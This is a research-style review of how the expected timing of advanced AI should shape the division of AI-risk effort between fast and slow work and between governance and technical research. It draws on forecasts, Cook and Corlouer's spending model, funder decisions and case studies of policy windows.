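Taylor estimates that the future is worth 29 per cent more if AI research is automated by 2035 than by 2027, and MacAskill estimates 54 per cent more. Cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 points (Taylor) or 1.5 points (MacAskill) in the 2027 scenario. Their estimates of how good the future is likely to be in the 2027 scenario differ by a factor of five, but this difference cancels out when each compares one date with another.

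The year 2045 comes out worse than 2035 largely because both authors think China would have more influence, and that a dominant China would be more likely to concentrate power in very few hands. (Taylor's four figures for 2045 actually multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14. This reduces the advantage of 2035 over 2045 from 93 per cent to about 75 per cent.)

These numbers are very uncertain. MacAskill and Taylor first expected later dates to be better to plan for, but changed their minds while making the estimates. They warn that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have made the 2027 scenario look best. They see their main contribution as the idea of including the value of the future, rather than the figures.

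The table supports this warning. Most of the gap between 2027 and 2035 comes from the rows on values and moral reflection. If those two rows had the same figures for 2035 as for 2027, the 2035 future would be worth only 4 per cent more by Taylor's estimates and 6 per cent more by MacAskill's. Taylor calls the figures in both rows "illegible guesses", and MacAskill felt especially unsure about the last one. The model also assumes that nearly all of the future's value depends on reaching something close to the best possible outcome, so someone who mainly wants to stop AI from killing people has much less reason to accept the extra 29 or 54 per cent.

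MacAskill and Taylor still find it plausible that researchers and policymakers who already know the field, and can start at once, would achieve enough additional reduction in takeover risk in the 2027 scenario to clear this hurdle. They therefore advise this group to focus on early dates, but advise funders to focus on dates closer to 2035. If AI arrives very soon, skilled people will be in short supply, and there won't be time to turn tens of billions of dollars into useful organisations. If it arrives later, money could pay for growing teams and perhaps for large numbers of AI researchers.

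The note doesn't account for how likely each scenario is, so readers have to do that themselves. A researcher who thinks the 2035 scenario is twice as likely as the 2027 one would have to reduce takeover risk by 2.6 to 3.1 times as much in the 2027 scenario as in the 2035 one to justify choosing the earlier date.

For trajectory work, the note tentatively recommends planning for the latest arrival dates, around 2045, because humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover if AI arrives then. It leaves open whether such work would do more good by that time, since people would understand the problems better, but those now close to the leading companies would probably have lost much of their influence. The recommendation seems weakest for preventing coups. Taylor puts the risk of a coup in a dominant United States at about 22 per cent in the 2027 scenario and only 7 per cent in the 2045 one, so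 prevention could reduce the risk by much more if AI arrives early.

### Does the field underrate slow work?

Ord thinks people who already work on AI risk focus too much on early arrival dates. In January 2026, *Propose a debate topic* (Tremlett, 2026) invited suggestions from the EA Forum, and Ord proposed that effective altruists were giving too little weight to late arrival. He said it made sense to hedge against early arrival, but current work was "less of a hedge and more of a full-on bet". He thinks governments make the opposite mistake.

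He developed the argument in *Broad Timelines* that March and concluded that the field probably underrates work that needs five or more years to produce results. His examples included Giving What We Can, which he and MacAskill founded in 2009 to encourage people to give to charity. It had more than 10,000 members by 2026, and he thinks it has done thousands of times as much good as his own donations could have done. He also recalled meeting Allan Dafoe about ten years earlier, when Dafoe was trying to found a field called "AI governance" and Ord did not know what he meant by it.

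Ryan Greenblatt, who is a member of technical staff at the safety organisation Redwood Research according to his forum profile, wrote the main reply. He agreed that people should spread their forecasts over many years, but thought most of them should still focus on early dates. He put the chance of full automation of AI research and development at about 25 per cent within two and a half years and 50 per cent within five. He also thought early dates offered more leverage because they were more neglected and carried higher risk, and because he expected people to think more clearly about a concrete, near-term situation.

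His most distinctive argument was that, in his experience, work aimed at early arrival usually stays useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late arrival is less useful if AI comes early. He was most sympathetic to the objection that much of the field's effort should go into improving the future after AI arrives, and that late dates may offer more leverage for this. He accepted neither claim, but was very unsure.

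The difference between the two forecasts explains only part of this dispute. If the two forecast events are treated as the same, a five-year project keeps about 80 per cent of its value on Ord's forecast and about 50 per cent on Greenblatt's, which is a difference of a factor of 1.6. A disagreement about leverage could easily change the project's value by more than that.

tlevin (2026), in *Timelines to what?*, built on Greenblatt's reply and put numbers on that leverage. The post replaces the date of arrival with the dates of the most important decisions about AI, some of which people will make well after arrival. Greenblatt had endorsed rough figures for these dates in conversation. The multipliers come from a survey that Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, ran internally in 2024 on a slightly different question. tlevin says they may be totally wrong.

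| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage | Share after adjusting for leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | ⅓ | 13% |

The post applies these weights to someone deciding whether to take a two-year master's degree in public policy from January 2027. The degree would make them 40 per cent more effective from 2029 to 2036 and have no effect after that. Taking the degree comes out slightly ahead without leverage, at 63 units to 60, but well behind with it, at about 61 to 87, because the student would miss the most valuable two years.

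The degree is the worse choice as long as work before 2029 has more than 1.2 times the leverage of work in the following eight years, so the multiplier doesn't need to be as high as three. But this assumes the student would be useful immediately. Someone who can't get a policy job without the degree gives up much less by studying for it.

Ord has since accepted part of the case for planning for early dates. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), he agreed that work for early dates is more concrete and more neglected, and that it prepares for the time when society is least ready. But he still thought it wrong to tell everyone to do only work that produces results in the next year or two. The chance of AI arriving first might reduce a five-year project's expected value by a fifth or even half, but this matters little if the project would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as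 much good as shorter work. He also thinks fear of regret distorts people's choices. Someone whose five-year project becomes obsolete after three years may feel like a "chump" even though it was the best choice given what they knew.

### What evidence would decide between them?

tlevin's figures make it possible to say how much better a slow project must be. The next table compares measures that take effect at different dates with one that takes effect immediately. It assumes that each measure lasts, and helps with every important decision made after it takes effect.

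| Measure takes effect | Good it must do, ignoring leverage | Good it must do, including leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 1 | 1 |
| January 2029 | 1.2 times | 1.8 times |
| January 2033 | 1.7 times | 3.1 times |
| January 2037 | 2.5 times | 7.8 times |

The last column probably overstates the case against laws and treaties, because tlevin chose the multipliers to apply to people's labour. A law already in force need not lose two-thirds of its value just because more people now work on the problem. But a project with ten times the impact exceeds every threshold in the table, so Ord can accept much of the case for early dates and still defend work that pays off slowly.

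The main disagreement is about how often slow projects are that much better. We can't tell from Ord's examples, because he chose them knowing they had succeeded. If one new organisation in a hundred does a thousand times as much good as the quick alternative and the rest do nothing, the average organisation still does ten times as much good. If only one in a thousand succeeds, the average is no better than the quick alternative, even before any discount for lateness. A list of slow projects started ten or fifteen years ago, including the failures, would be good evidence on this.

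Researchers could also test Greenblatt's claim about transfer fairly easily by sorting projects from around 2020 by the arrival date their founders had in mind and checking which are useful today. The examples in earlier sections give mixed evidence. A small team built tests for dangerous capabilities in the models of 2022 and 2023, and other companies later adopted the approach. But Dafoe's attempt to found a field, which took most of a decade to produce results, trained people who now work on urgent problems. Others on the forum also doubted that planning for early dates does little harm if AI comes late. One reader argued that companies such as Anthropic use the prospect of early arrival to justify building more powerful AI.

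Knowing what people are working on now would also help. Ord admits that he can't see the whole range of work, and tlevin isn't sure that the field is far from the balance that the adjusted figures imply. Another commenter on Ord's essay thought there was too little preparation for early arrival, because much research on problems other than alignment doesn't explain how anyone could solve them in time. Delaney suggests measuring how much effort goes towards each date. Until somebody does, claims that the field should shift towards earlier or later dates will rest mostly on guesses about its current balance.

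### What this means for governance work

Governance measures that can take effect within about two years, such as company rules, state bills and amendments to existing laws, look good on every view described here. Planning for early dates therefore does not necessarily favour technical work over governance. Delaney thinks policy work inside AI developers can matter even if AI arrives very soon. Greenblatt has encouraged people worried about catastrophic risks to consider joining the groups that defended state AI laws, including children's safety organisations such as Common Sense. He thinks people neglect these jobs partly because they seem low-status.

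For measures that take roughly two to seven years, such as a new national law, the choice depends more on who is choosing. An experienced policy specialist who accepts the case for early dates should want the law to do two or three times as much good as quicker work, or to start helping before it is fully in force. A funder who follows Forethought's advice has more reason to support such a law, since one in force by 2033 would be ready for the 2035 scenario. Delaney thinks American government policy is useful for almost any arrival date, but that domestic policy in China and in middle powers matters more if AI arrives later.

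Work that takes longer than seven years, including many treaties and new professional fields, is the hardest to justify on tlevin's figures. It makes most sense for people who have an unusually good opportunity or who want to improve the world after AI arrives. Ord's example is building a European alternative to American AI, which would be pointless if AI arrives in two years but could be the most important thing to do if it arrives in ten.

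Greenblatt is less opposed to slow work than his reply might suggest. He has written elsewhere that people concerned with the long-term future invest too little in building their community, especially in retreats. A community of flexible people can work on whatever problem proves urgent, so it avoids the main weakness of plans made for one late date. Similarly, an official trained now could help with an emergency in 2028 or run an agency in 2040, whereas a detailed treaty written for the technology of 2040 has little use before then.

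Not everyone needs to prepare for every date. Ord would rather have people specialise, so that those who can achieve something now keep doing so and those who could build an institution over a decade don't give up on it. Delaney agrees that people with identical forecasts should often plan for different dates. In Delaney's view, staff at AI companies and in key government posts should plan for the earliest dates, and high-school students for later ones.

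Governments have less justification for planning around a single date. Ord compares them to a town beside a volcano that might erupt within a year or not for ten years. The town needs an evacuation plan now, because earthworks to divert the lava would take too long to build if the eruption came soon. But if it only plans the evacuation and the volcano stays quiet, it will have missed years it could have used to build the earthworks.

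*Enough about AI timelines* argues that a measure is probably too fragile to be worth pursuing if the case for it depends on small changes in the forecasts. This is sensible advice about monthly updates. But the usefulness of even a well-designed treaty that takes eight years depends on whether AI takes longer than that, and some problems may have no quicker remedy.

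## How should effort be divided between governance and technical work over time?

There is a better case for starting the slowest work first than for any particular split between governance and technical work, which the published models do not support. Laws and institutions that take a long time to set up have to be started early to exist when AI arrives, whereas faster work of either kind can start later.

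### Ord's reasons for working early or late

Toby Ord set out the general problem in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* in 2014, when few people worked on AI risk. He gave one reason to delay work and four reasons to do it soon.

His reason for waiting was that people see distant threats poorly, which he called nearsightedness. Someone might spend ten years making self-improving AI safer, then find that the main danger lay elsewhere, that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway, or that regulation mattered more. If she had waited until she knew this, she could have chosen better work.

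His four reasons for starting early apply to different kinds of work:

- **Course setting** means working out whether the field is heading in the wrong direction. The sooner people find out, the less effort they waste.
- **Self-improvement** means gaining lasting abilities, such as a degree, a better-run organisation or political influence. People who gain them early have more years to use them.
- **Growth** means using effort to obtain more effort later, by investing money or recruiting people.
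- **Serial depth** is the number of stages that have to follow one another. Builders can't start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, so extra workers at the end can't fully make up for a late start.

Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research was worth less than a tenth of what it would be worth later, and that early work on growth or direction was worth ten times as much. He suggested that the best career advice might change over the decades, from building a movement to gathering flexible resources and then to specialist technical work.

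Political influence is one of the flexible resources Ord wanted people to build early. That doesn't mean all governance work should come first, because a detailed rule for the AI of 2040 suffers from nearsightedness just as much as a detailed technical fix does. Ord also wanted some specialist research early, because it would show whether the risk was credible, win academic respect and help with fundraising.

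He was least sure about serial depth, because the examples he knew from business took a couple of years at most. There are longer examples in governance, such as the Council of Europe's AI convention, which took four and a half years to prepare and negotiate. Twice as many diplomats would not have halved that time.

### What if there are not 25 years left?

Ord assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. He relied on a survey of 174 experts, whose median date for a 50 per cent chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040 (2050 among leading researchers). He now thinks transformative AI has about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, and other forecasters expect it sooner.

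A shorter horizon weakens the case for movement building most. Ord thought that an hour of early movement building could well produce a hundred hours of work later. If a movement grows by 20 per cent a year, that return takes about 25 years. In five years, the same hour produces only two and a half hours. Recruiting may still beat direct work at that rate, but not by enough to justify a talented engineer or lobbyist setting their own work aside.

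The case for waiting also weakens as AI gets closer, because people can predict conditions better and have less to learn by waiting. Both changes are reasons for more direct work now, whether technical or political.

As the time left shrinks, the time needed for steps that must happen in sequence becomes a hard limit. With 25 years left, campaigners can start a seven-year treaty effort at any point in the first 18 and still finish. With seven years left they have to start immediately, and with five they need a different plan because the treaty would take too long.

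In 2014, Ord recommended more work on direction, self-improvement and growth "over the next decade". That decade ended in 2024, so even people who still expect AI in the 2040s should not simply repeat his advice.

### Cook and Corlouer's model

Ord hoped somebody would study these effects quantitatively. Cook and Corlouer (2022) did so in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* by imagining a single funder who controls all the money set aside for AI risk. Each year, the funder decides how much to spend on research, how much on influence, and how much to save.

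Research here means everything that would help people make artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe if they had complete control over it, including knowledge, skilled researchers and safe models. Influence means control over how AGI gets built, through anything from personal contacts to legislation, so it is broader than governance work.

The model treats money (M), research (R) and influence (I) as stocks that rise and fall. In slightly simplified notation, with x for yearly spending on research and y for yearly spending on influence, they change at these rates:

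dM/dt = r × M − x − y

dR/dt = x^η × R^α − λ × R

dI/dt = y^θ × I^β × c(t) − μ × I

The first equation adds the return on savings, r, and subtracts spending. In the other two, the exponents η and θ set how quickly the returns to spending diminish. Cook guessed 0.3 for research and 0.2 for influence, so doubling a year's spending would produce 23 per cent more new research or 15 per cent more new influence.

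The exponents α and β determine whether an existing stock makes the next unit cheaper. Cook guessed that it makes no difference for research, but that people who are already trusted gain influence more easily. The factor c(t) represents competition from others who want influence over AI. He guessed that the same money bought 60 per cent as much influence in 2022 as in 2015, and would eventually buy 2 per cent as much. The stocks lose value at rates λ and μ. He chose 3 per cent a year for research and 25 per cent for influence, which gives influence a half-life of 2.8 years.

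Research and influence together determine preparedness, P:

P = [γ × R^ρ + (1 − γ) × I^ρ]^(1 ÷ ρ)

γ is the importance of research relative to influence, and ρ sets how well one can replace the other. If ρ is 1, they are perfect substitutes, and enough research makes up for having no influence. If ρ is a large negative number, preparedness depends almost entirely on whichever is scarcer. Cook set ρ to 0.3 because he saw the problem as mainly technical but thought nobody could solve it in practice without influencing developers.

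An S-shaped curve, like the one Delaney mentions, then converts preparedness into the chance of success, Q:

Q = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−l × (P − P₀)))

P₀ is the preparedness that gives even odds, and l is the steepness of the curve. (The technical appendix leaves out the division, which would give probabilities above 1, but a simpler version of the model in the same appendix has it right.)

AGI might arrive at any time, so the last step averages the chance of success over all possible arrival dates:

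U = ∫ Q(t) × f(t) × e^(−d × t) dt

f(t) is the probability density of arrival at time t, and d is a discount of 2 per cent a year for other disasters that would make the work useless. A computer program searches for the spending schedule that makes U as large as possible, though it may miss the best one.

### The results

The model has about 40 inputs. Cook chose their values in 2022 after thinking about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". The results follow from those guesses. The table gives the approximate share of its capital that the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030.

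| Chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022 | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (easy) | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| 10% (medium) | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| 4% (hard) | 35% | 8% | 5% |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were spending at most 3 per cent a year. If the problem is hard and AGI is distant, the best spending schedule saves more, so that the funder can later afford to reach the point where additional work makes the most difference.

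Research and influence each received about half of the spending in every scenario. After 2030, influence spending fell faster because competition made influence more expensive. But the even split depends heavily on ρ, which sets how well research and influence can substitute for each other. If they are perfect substitutes, nearly all the money should go to research, which lasts longer and whose returns diminish more slowly. If they are very poor substitutes, the funder should hurry to buy influence, because Cook assumed the field has much more research than influence, after adjusting for importance. The model therefore can't give a firm split to someone who is unsure how well research can replace influence.

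The main results assume that nobody knows in advance when AGI will arrive, but Cook and Corlouer also tried adding a warning. If funders had six months' notice and could spend 10 per cent of their money in that time, the discounted chance of success rose by 36 per cent. With a year's notice and 20 per cent of the money, it rose by 56 per cent. These are proportional gains, so a 20 per cent chance would become roughly 27 or 31 per cent. Cook and Corlouer were surprised to find that the prospect of a warning also increased the best rate of spending beforehand.

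When AGI was probably close, saving for a late arrival was only occasionally the best choice. This required that the chance of success be low now but much higher after a few decades of preparation, that the discount rate be low, and that influence either stay affordable or matter little. Spending heavily for an early arrival could make sense even with a median date of 2050, if research was a poor substitute for influence and influence either faded quickly or was about to become expensive. Scarce influence can therefore be a reason to fund governance work sooner.

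In an addition to the article, Cook replaced most of the single guesses with ranges. The best constant spending rate was then 4 to 6 per cent a year, and the best two-stage plan was about 8 per cent until 2030 and 6 per cent afterwards. These results support spending faster than funders did in 2022, but the increase is much smaller than the 35 per cent figure implied. They are not evidence for an even split, because Cook assumed one from the start.

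### Adding a delay to influence

In all these equations, spending adds to both stocks immediately, so money for a treaty campaign becomes influence on the day the funder spends it. The setting for "serial" research makes each new unit more expensive as research accumulates, but it doesn't impose a minimum time on any stage. The model therefore leaves out the serial depth that Ord described.

A lag of L years changes the influence equation to

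dI/dt = y(t − L)^θ × I^β × c(t − L) − μ × I

New influence now depends on what the funder spent L years ago. It helps only if AGI hasn't arrived in the meantime, so its expected value falls roughly in proportion to the survival probability, S(L). Suppose that an even split would be best without a lag, and treat the importance of an extra unit of each stock as fixed. If r and i are the shares that go to research and influence, the best split with the lag satisfies

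(i ÷ 0.5)^0.8 = S(L) × (r ÷ 0.5)^0.7, where r + i = 1

The powers come from Cook's guesses about diminishing returns (1 − 0.2 and 1 − 0.3).

| Chance that influence arrives in time | Share for influence | Share for research |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 43% | 57% |
| 50% | 29% | 71% |
| 25% | 14% | 86% |

A five-year lag has about an 80 per cent chance of ending in time on Ord's forecast and about a 50 per cent chance on Greenblatt's. A lag of that length therefore moves between 7 and 21 per cent of the budget towards research. Influence keeps a substantial share even when that chance is 50 per cent, because the first money spent on it does the most good.

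The table probably exaggerates the shift, because technical work has lags too and only the difference between the lags matters. If research takes two years to pay off, influence takes five and the hazard rate is 10 per cent a year, influence should get about 40 per cent of effort. The shift is also smaller when research is a poor substitute for influence, because influence becomes more valuable as it gets scarcer.

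Laws also tend to last much longer than the influence in the model. A loss of 25 per cent a year might suit friendships with staff at an AI company, but Freitas-Groff's referendum study found a half-life of about 50 years for the effect of passing a law. If a unit of influence takes L years to appear and then fades at rate μ, the expected amount left when AGI arrives is

e^(−h × L) × h ÷ (h + μ)

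where h is the hazard rate. At 10 per cent a year, this gives 0.29 for a contact that works immediately and 0.53 for a law that takes five years. The contact does better only if the hazard rate is above about 17 per cent, which means a median arrival date just over four years away. But at the 10 per cent rate, the law's usefulness, and not just its time in force, needs a half-life of at least six years or so for it to beat the contact. Anyone who adds a lag to the model should therefore change the loss rate as well, or the result will be biased against laws.

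The delay before governance work pays off also affects when to fund it. If AGI were certain to arrive in January 2035, a funder would have to start a five-year measure by January 2030, but could pay for quick technical fixes until a few months before arrival. A year's warning would be too little time for a new treaty. Influence that works quickly and then fades, such as good relations with a company's safety team, is most valuable shortly before arrival. Governance work therefore belongs both early, to establish laws and institutions, and late, to influence company decisions.

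### How much difference does the forecast make?

Dickens had already used a simpler model to ask whether people who expect AGI soon should spend faster. In *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, funders decide once a decade how much to spend on safety research and how much to invest. If they fund enough research before AGI arrives, humanity survives and they can spend the remaining money on other good things.

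The best rate of spending peaked at about 3 per cent a year when the median arrival date was around 2050. It was 5 per cent a year for the first decade when the median was ten years away. When the median was a century away, the best plan was to spend nothing for 50 years. These results support the common view that a closer date calls for faster spending, but the rates are far below Cook and Corlouer's 25 to 35 per cent for a similar horizon.

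Much of the gap is probably because Dickens valued the money left over if AGI arrives safely, while Cook and Corlouer counted only the chance of success. An earlier version of Dickens's model also ignored leftover money, and its best rates were much higher. A funder has to decide how useful money will be after AGI before choosing between the two models.

Dickens's model includes no governance work, and it assumes that money becomes research instantly, which he admitted was unrealistic. A commenter argued that the field lacked people more than money, and asked how they should divide their time between direct work and recruiting. In reply, Dickens supposed that the field had 1 per cent of the people it needed, that recruiting increased this by 20 per cent a year, and that the median date for AGI was 2050. Under these assumptions, the best plan was to do nothing but recruit until 2050. The field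 would take about 25 years to reach the number of people it needed, so the plan would mean doing no direct work in the half of cases in which AGI arrives before 2050. Dickens wasn't sure he had modelled labour correctly, but the example shows how strongly an assumption of steady growth favours delaying direct work.

Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, used his model to estimate what a better forecast is worth. He compared a forecast with a median of 2027 against one from Metaculus with a median of 2039. A funder who was nearly certain of the later date, then became nearly certain of the earlier one and changed plans, would raise the chance of success by about 40 per cent as judged by the new forecast. The opposite correction was worth about 20 per cent. Changing one's confidence by less than ten percentage points was worth almost nothing.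 (Cook also writes that people who are confident of early arrival have the most to gain from better forecasts, which is hard to square with these two figures.)

Metaculus users have since moved their median forecast for a similar event to 2030, so funders who planned around 2039 should probably have changed their plans by now. They don't need to change them again after every new benchmark result.

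### Problems with the models

One critic, who had modelled the same decision as a game between funders, thought Cook and Corlouer's approach was largely on the right track if one funder could direct the whole budget. Otherwise, each funder has to consider how the others will respond. Cook replied that AI safety funders share a goal closely enough to be treated as one, and guessed that most of their spending did little to change how AI companies behave. But much governance work aims to change how companies behave, so the single-funder assumption is least convincing for the half of the budget that goes to influence.

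The same critic found an error serious enough to make the quantitative conclusions unreliable. Cook meant money to achieve less after a warning than before it, so he gave research spending an exponent of 0.05 after the warning and 0.3 before. Measured in millions, spending of $400 million a year gives 1.3 after the warning (400^0.05) and 6.0 before (400^0.3), as he intended. Measured in billions, the same spending gives 0.96 after and 0.76 before, so money appears to achieve more after the warning. Cook replied that he had measured money in millions and that the main results involved no spending after a warning. He planned to replace the second exponent with a simple multiplier. The error therefore doesn't affect the main spending rates, but the gains of 36 and 56 per cent from a warning still depend on an arbitrary choice of units.

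Cook and Corlouer thought the model's biggest weakness was how it treats research the funder doesn't control. Leaving this research out hardly matters if there is very little of it, but if there is a lot, the funder's schedule makes little difference.

The model's assumption that spending can't change when AGI arrives is a bigger problem for governance work. Cook and Corlouer expected this to have little effect on the results because the field had too little power to delay AGI, especially if it was coming soon. That is harder to assume in late 2026, when AI companies have paused some of their own training and the heads of several have called for a slower pace. Even a short delay would give technical researchers more time, so a model that allowed for it would give influence a larger share.

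The starting budget also soon went out of date. Cook and Corlouer estimated that donors had committed $32.3 billion to effective altruism as a whole and assumed at least $4 billion of this was for AI risk. More than half the total was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed a few weeks after they published. In their model, halving the starting budget cuts the discounted chance of success from 32 to 22 per cent.

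### How MIRI changed its priorities

MIRI put policy ahead of technical research partly because the research would be slow to produce results. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast was that AGI was nine years away.

Until then, MIRI had roughly followed the order that Ord recommended. From about 2006 to 2012 it mainly built communities, and from 2013 it concentrated on research. But in 2020 its leaders concluded that the research programme they had begun in 2017 had largely failed. They also chose policy for a reason unrelated to delays. After ChatGPT, politicians and the public took warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected, so policy work seemed more likely to succeed.

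Some readers of MIRI's update wondered whether people hired for technical research could do political work. One thought the move to political work would probably do harm, because MIRI would gain little political influence while discouraging others from technical research. That risk is largest for an organisation whose staff have rare technical skills, and it is a reason to hire new people for policy work instead of reassigning researchers.

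MIRI has since made this change, and it now supports only a small amount of technical alignment work. According to its fundraising post (MIRI, 2025), it expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025. Its central budget for 2026 was about $8 million, with $3.2 million for outreach, $2.6 million for operations and $2.3 million for research, which includes most of its governance work. Its communications team had about seven full-time staff.

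MIRI aimed to raise $6 million but received $3.4 million, including $1.6 million in matching funds. The posts it listed in autumn 2026 were still about policy and communication, including a memo on China's willingness to discuss AI governance and a workshop on technical governance research.

### Why one fund replaced another

In August 2026, the donation platform EA Funds closed its Long-Term Future Fund and started a Transformative AI Fund. The old fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, totaling just under $35 million. It closed because its managers had other work they thought was more valuable and many other funders had entered the field. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* does not mention slow payoffs as a reason.

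They were also tired of legal complications. Grants to individuals, to for-profit companies and for work close to policy or advocacy took a lot of time and created risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that houses the funds. Over time this affected which grants the outgoing lead was willing to consider. MIRI's charitable status also limits its policy work. Legal constraints like these, which models of AI timelines don't include, may lead a funder to support less governance work than it would like.

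EA Funds' new *Transformative AI Fund* does give a delay as a reason for acting now. EA Funds expects a large increase in donations from people made rich by AI, and worries that there won't be enough organisations to use the money well. It cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that this wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to planned philanthropic spending. She thinks the next 12 to 18 months will have a disproportionate effect on whether the ecosystem grows large enough in time. Large donors mostly support established organisations, so new ones first need small grants to get started. The fund's grants are typically between $10,000 and $150,000.

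This is Ord's serial depth compressed into a couple of years. It also differs from Cook and Corlouer's model, in which new money comes only from the growth of existing money. A funder who expects much richer donors to arrive soon has little reason to save its own small budget, and good reason to build something those donors can support. (Cook and Corlouer did some early experiments with new donors and doubted that they would change the results much.)

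But the lags can add up. If a new group needs two years to become effective and then works on a law that takes four more, the first grant takes six years to produce results. At a hazard rate of 10 per cent a year, the chance that those results come before AGI is 55 per cent. A new group that tests models or advises regulators on existing duties could be useful much sooner. The fund supports both technical safety and governance, but its launch announcement doesn't say how it will divide money between them. It started with only about $1 million, and Giving What We Can has not yet evaluated it, according to its *Effective Altruism Funds*.

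### How many people and how much money?

Governance has been catching up with technical work in staff numbers. An informal count found about 600 people working full-time on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical work in 2025. An earlier estimate for 2022 was 300 and 100. The ratio of technical to non-technical staff fell from three to one to about six to five in three years.

Some of this change may come from better counting. In the 2025 list, non-technical organisations founded before 2022 had about 250 staff, and it seems unlikely that they all grew so quickly. Those founded since then had roughly 240, including an estimated 85 at government bodies in Britain, the United States and the EU. Many of these newer organisations started after ChatGPT made AI a political subject, so the growth probably reflects a new opportunity more than anyone's calculation about how long governance work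 takes to have an effect.

The count covers only people at organisations that work on AI safety. A researcher at one university centre said the list had greatly understated the centre's staff, and thought it left out many Chinese groups and academics. The list may also overcount, since an employee of a Cambridge centre listed with 25 governance staff guessed that only about a quarter of the centre's work was relevant to transformative AI. Errors this large could easily mean that governance has more people than technical work, or far fewer.

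Funding is harder to trace. Cook and Corlouer very roughly divided Coefficient Giving's AI risk grants from August 2015 to autumn 2022 into $132 million for research and $111 million for influence, or 54 and 46 per cent. This is close to the even split their model produced, but they used the same figures to estimate how much research and influence the field already had, so the match doesn't test the model.

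More recent sources show more clearly who gives the money than what it is for. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November, says that many of its figures are guesses and that some money may appear under more than one funder. An earlier copy of the bulletin puts Coefficient Giving's total giving in 2025, for all causes, at around $1 billion. For AI safety, it counts only the grants that Coefficient Giving has made public, because the size of the others is unknown.

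## Can governance work be prepared in advance, hastened or used to gain time?

Advocates can do much of the work on a law before any government wants to pass it, and after a shock a government may adopt a finished draft within weeks. Some governance work could also delay the arrival of advanced AI, which would give every slow project a better chance of finishing in time. But when AI companies slowed down in 2026, they did so briefly and voluntarily.

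### Waiting for a policy window

In the late 1970s the political scientist John Kingdon interviewed people who worked on American health and transport policy to learn why governments suddenly take up ideas they have ignored for years. *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes three "streams" that run largely independently. Officials worry about certain problems, specialists develop and refine proposals, and politics changes with elections and the public mood. A policy window opens when a problem becomes pressing or the politics shifts. It soon closes, so the proposals that benefit are usually ones that somebody has already worked out.

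The American drug law of 1962 is a well-documented case. Senator Estes Kefauver opened hearings on the drug industry in December 1959, and in April 1961 he introduced a bill that would, among other things, have made companies prove their drugs worked. By June 1962 a Senate committee had stripped out much of it. Then, on 15 July, the *Washington Post* reported that Frances Kelsey, a government reviewer, had kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market. The drug had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. The Senate passed a stronger bill in August by 78 votes to none, and President Kennedy signed it on 10 October.

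Preparation had taken more than two and a half years, and adoption took twelve weeks from the news report. The law's best-known rule, on effectiveness, had little to do with the shock. Thalidomide's problem was safety, and officials could already refuse unsafe drugs, but Kefauver had the effectiveness rule ready. Carrying out the law was still slow, and the Food and Drug Administration was still finishing its review of older drugs in the 1980s.

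For a measure that needs a window, the payoff lag is roughly

lag = preparation + wait for a window + adoption + time until the duty works

Nobody controls the wait, so a funder can't promise a date. But being ready makes a large difference. Suppose that preparation takes two years, windows open at random at a rate of 25 per cent a year, and a measure needs one more year to pass and start working. With a hazard rate of 10 per cent a year for transformative AI, the chance that the measure works in time is

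e^(−0.1 × 2) × 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.1) × e^(−0.1 × 1) ≈ 53%

The middle fraction is the chance that a window opens before AI arrives. A group that starts drafting only when the first window opens will probably miss it and have to wait for a second, which cuts its chance to about 38 per cent.

The example treats windows and arrival as unrelated, but more capable AI can do more damage, so shocks may become more frequent as arrival gets closer and less time remains to act on them. A measure that an existing regulator could enforce the same month would then be worth more than one that needs a new agency.

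In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Jess Whittlestone, who advises on AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, suggests writing blueprints for regulation that no government would pass today, so that they are ready if an incident makes governments more willing to act. She notes how quickly political interest can fade. Britain held an "AI Safety Summit" in November 2023, but at the Paris summit in the same series in early 2025, the American vice president said he was not there to talk about AI safety.

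She would also pursue measures that serve a government's other goals. A public body that tracks AI capabilities can help with industrial policy and national security, and preparing for an AI-assisted attack on a power grid makes sense whether or not a minister worries about extinction from AI. These measures don't depend on a policy window. Somebody has to keep revising the blueprints that do, because a rule written for the models of 2026 may not suit those of 2029.

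### Is it better to act early or late?

Having a draft ready doesn't settle when a government should adopt it. David Collingridge described this difficulty, now known as Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can change it easily but can't foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised favouring decisions that can be corrected cheaply and making sure to discover mistakes quickly.

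AI policy has already run into both sides of the dilemma between legislating early and waiting. The first draft of the AI Act, published in 2021, had no chapter on the general-purpose models that are now the main concern, and Freitas-Groff's work on referendums suggests that a badly aimed law could stay on the books for decades. Meanwhile, large sums have come to depend on rapid progress. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while claiming a potential market of $30 trillion. A rule that slows such a company has more opponents now than it would have had in 2021.

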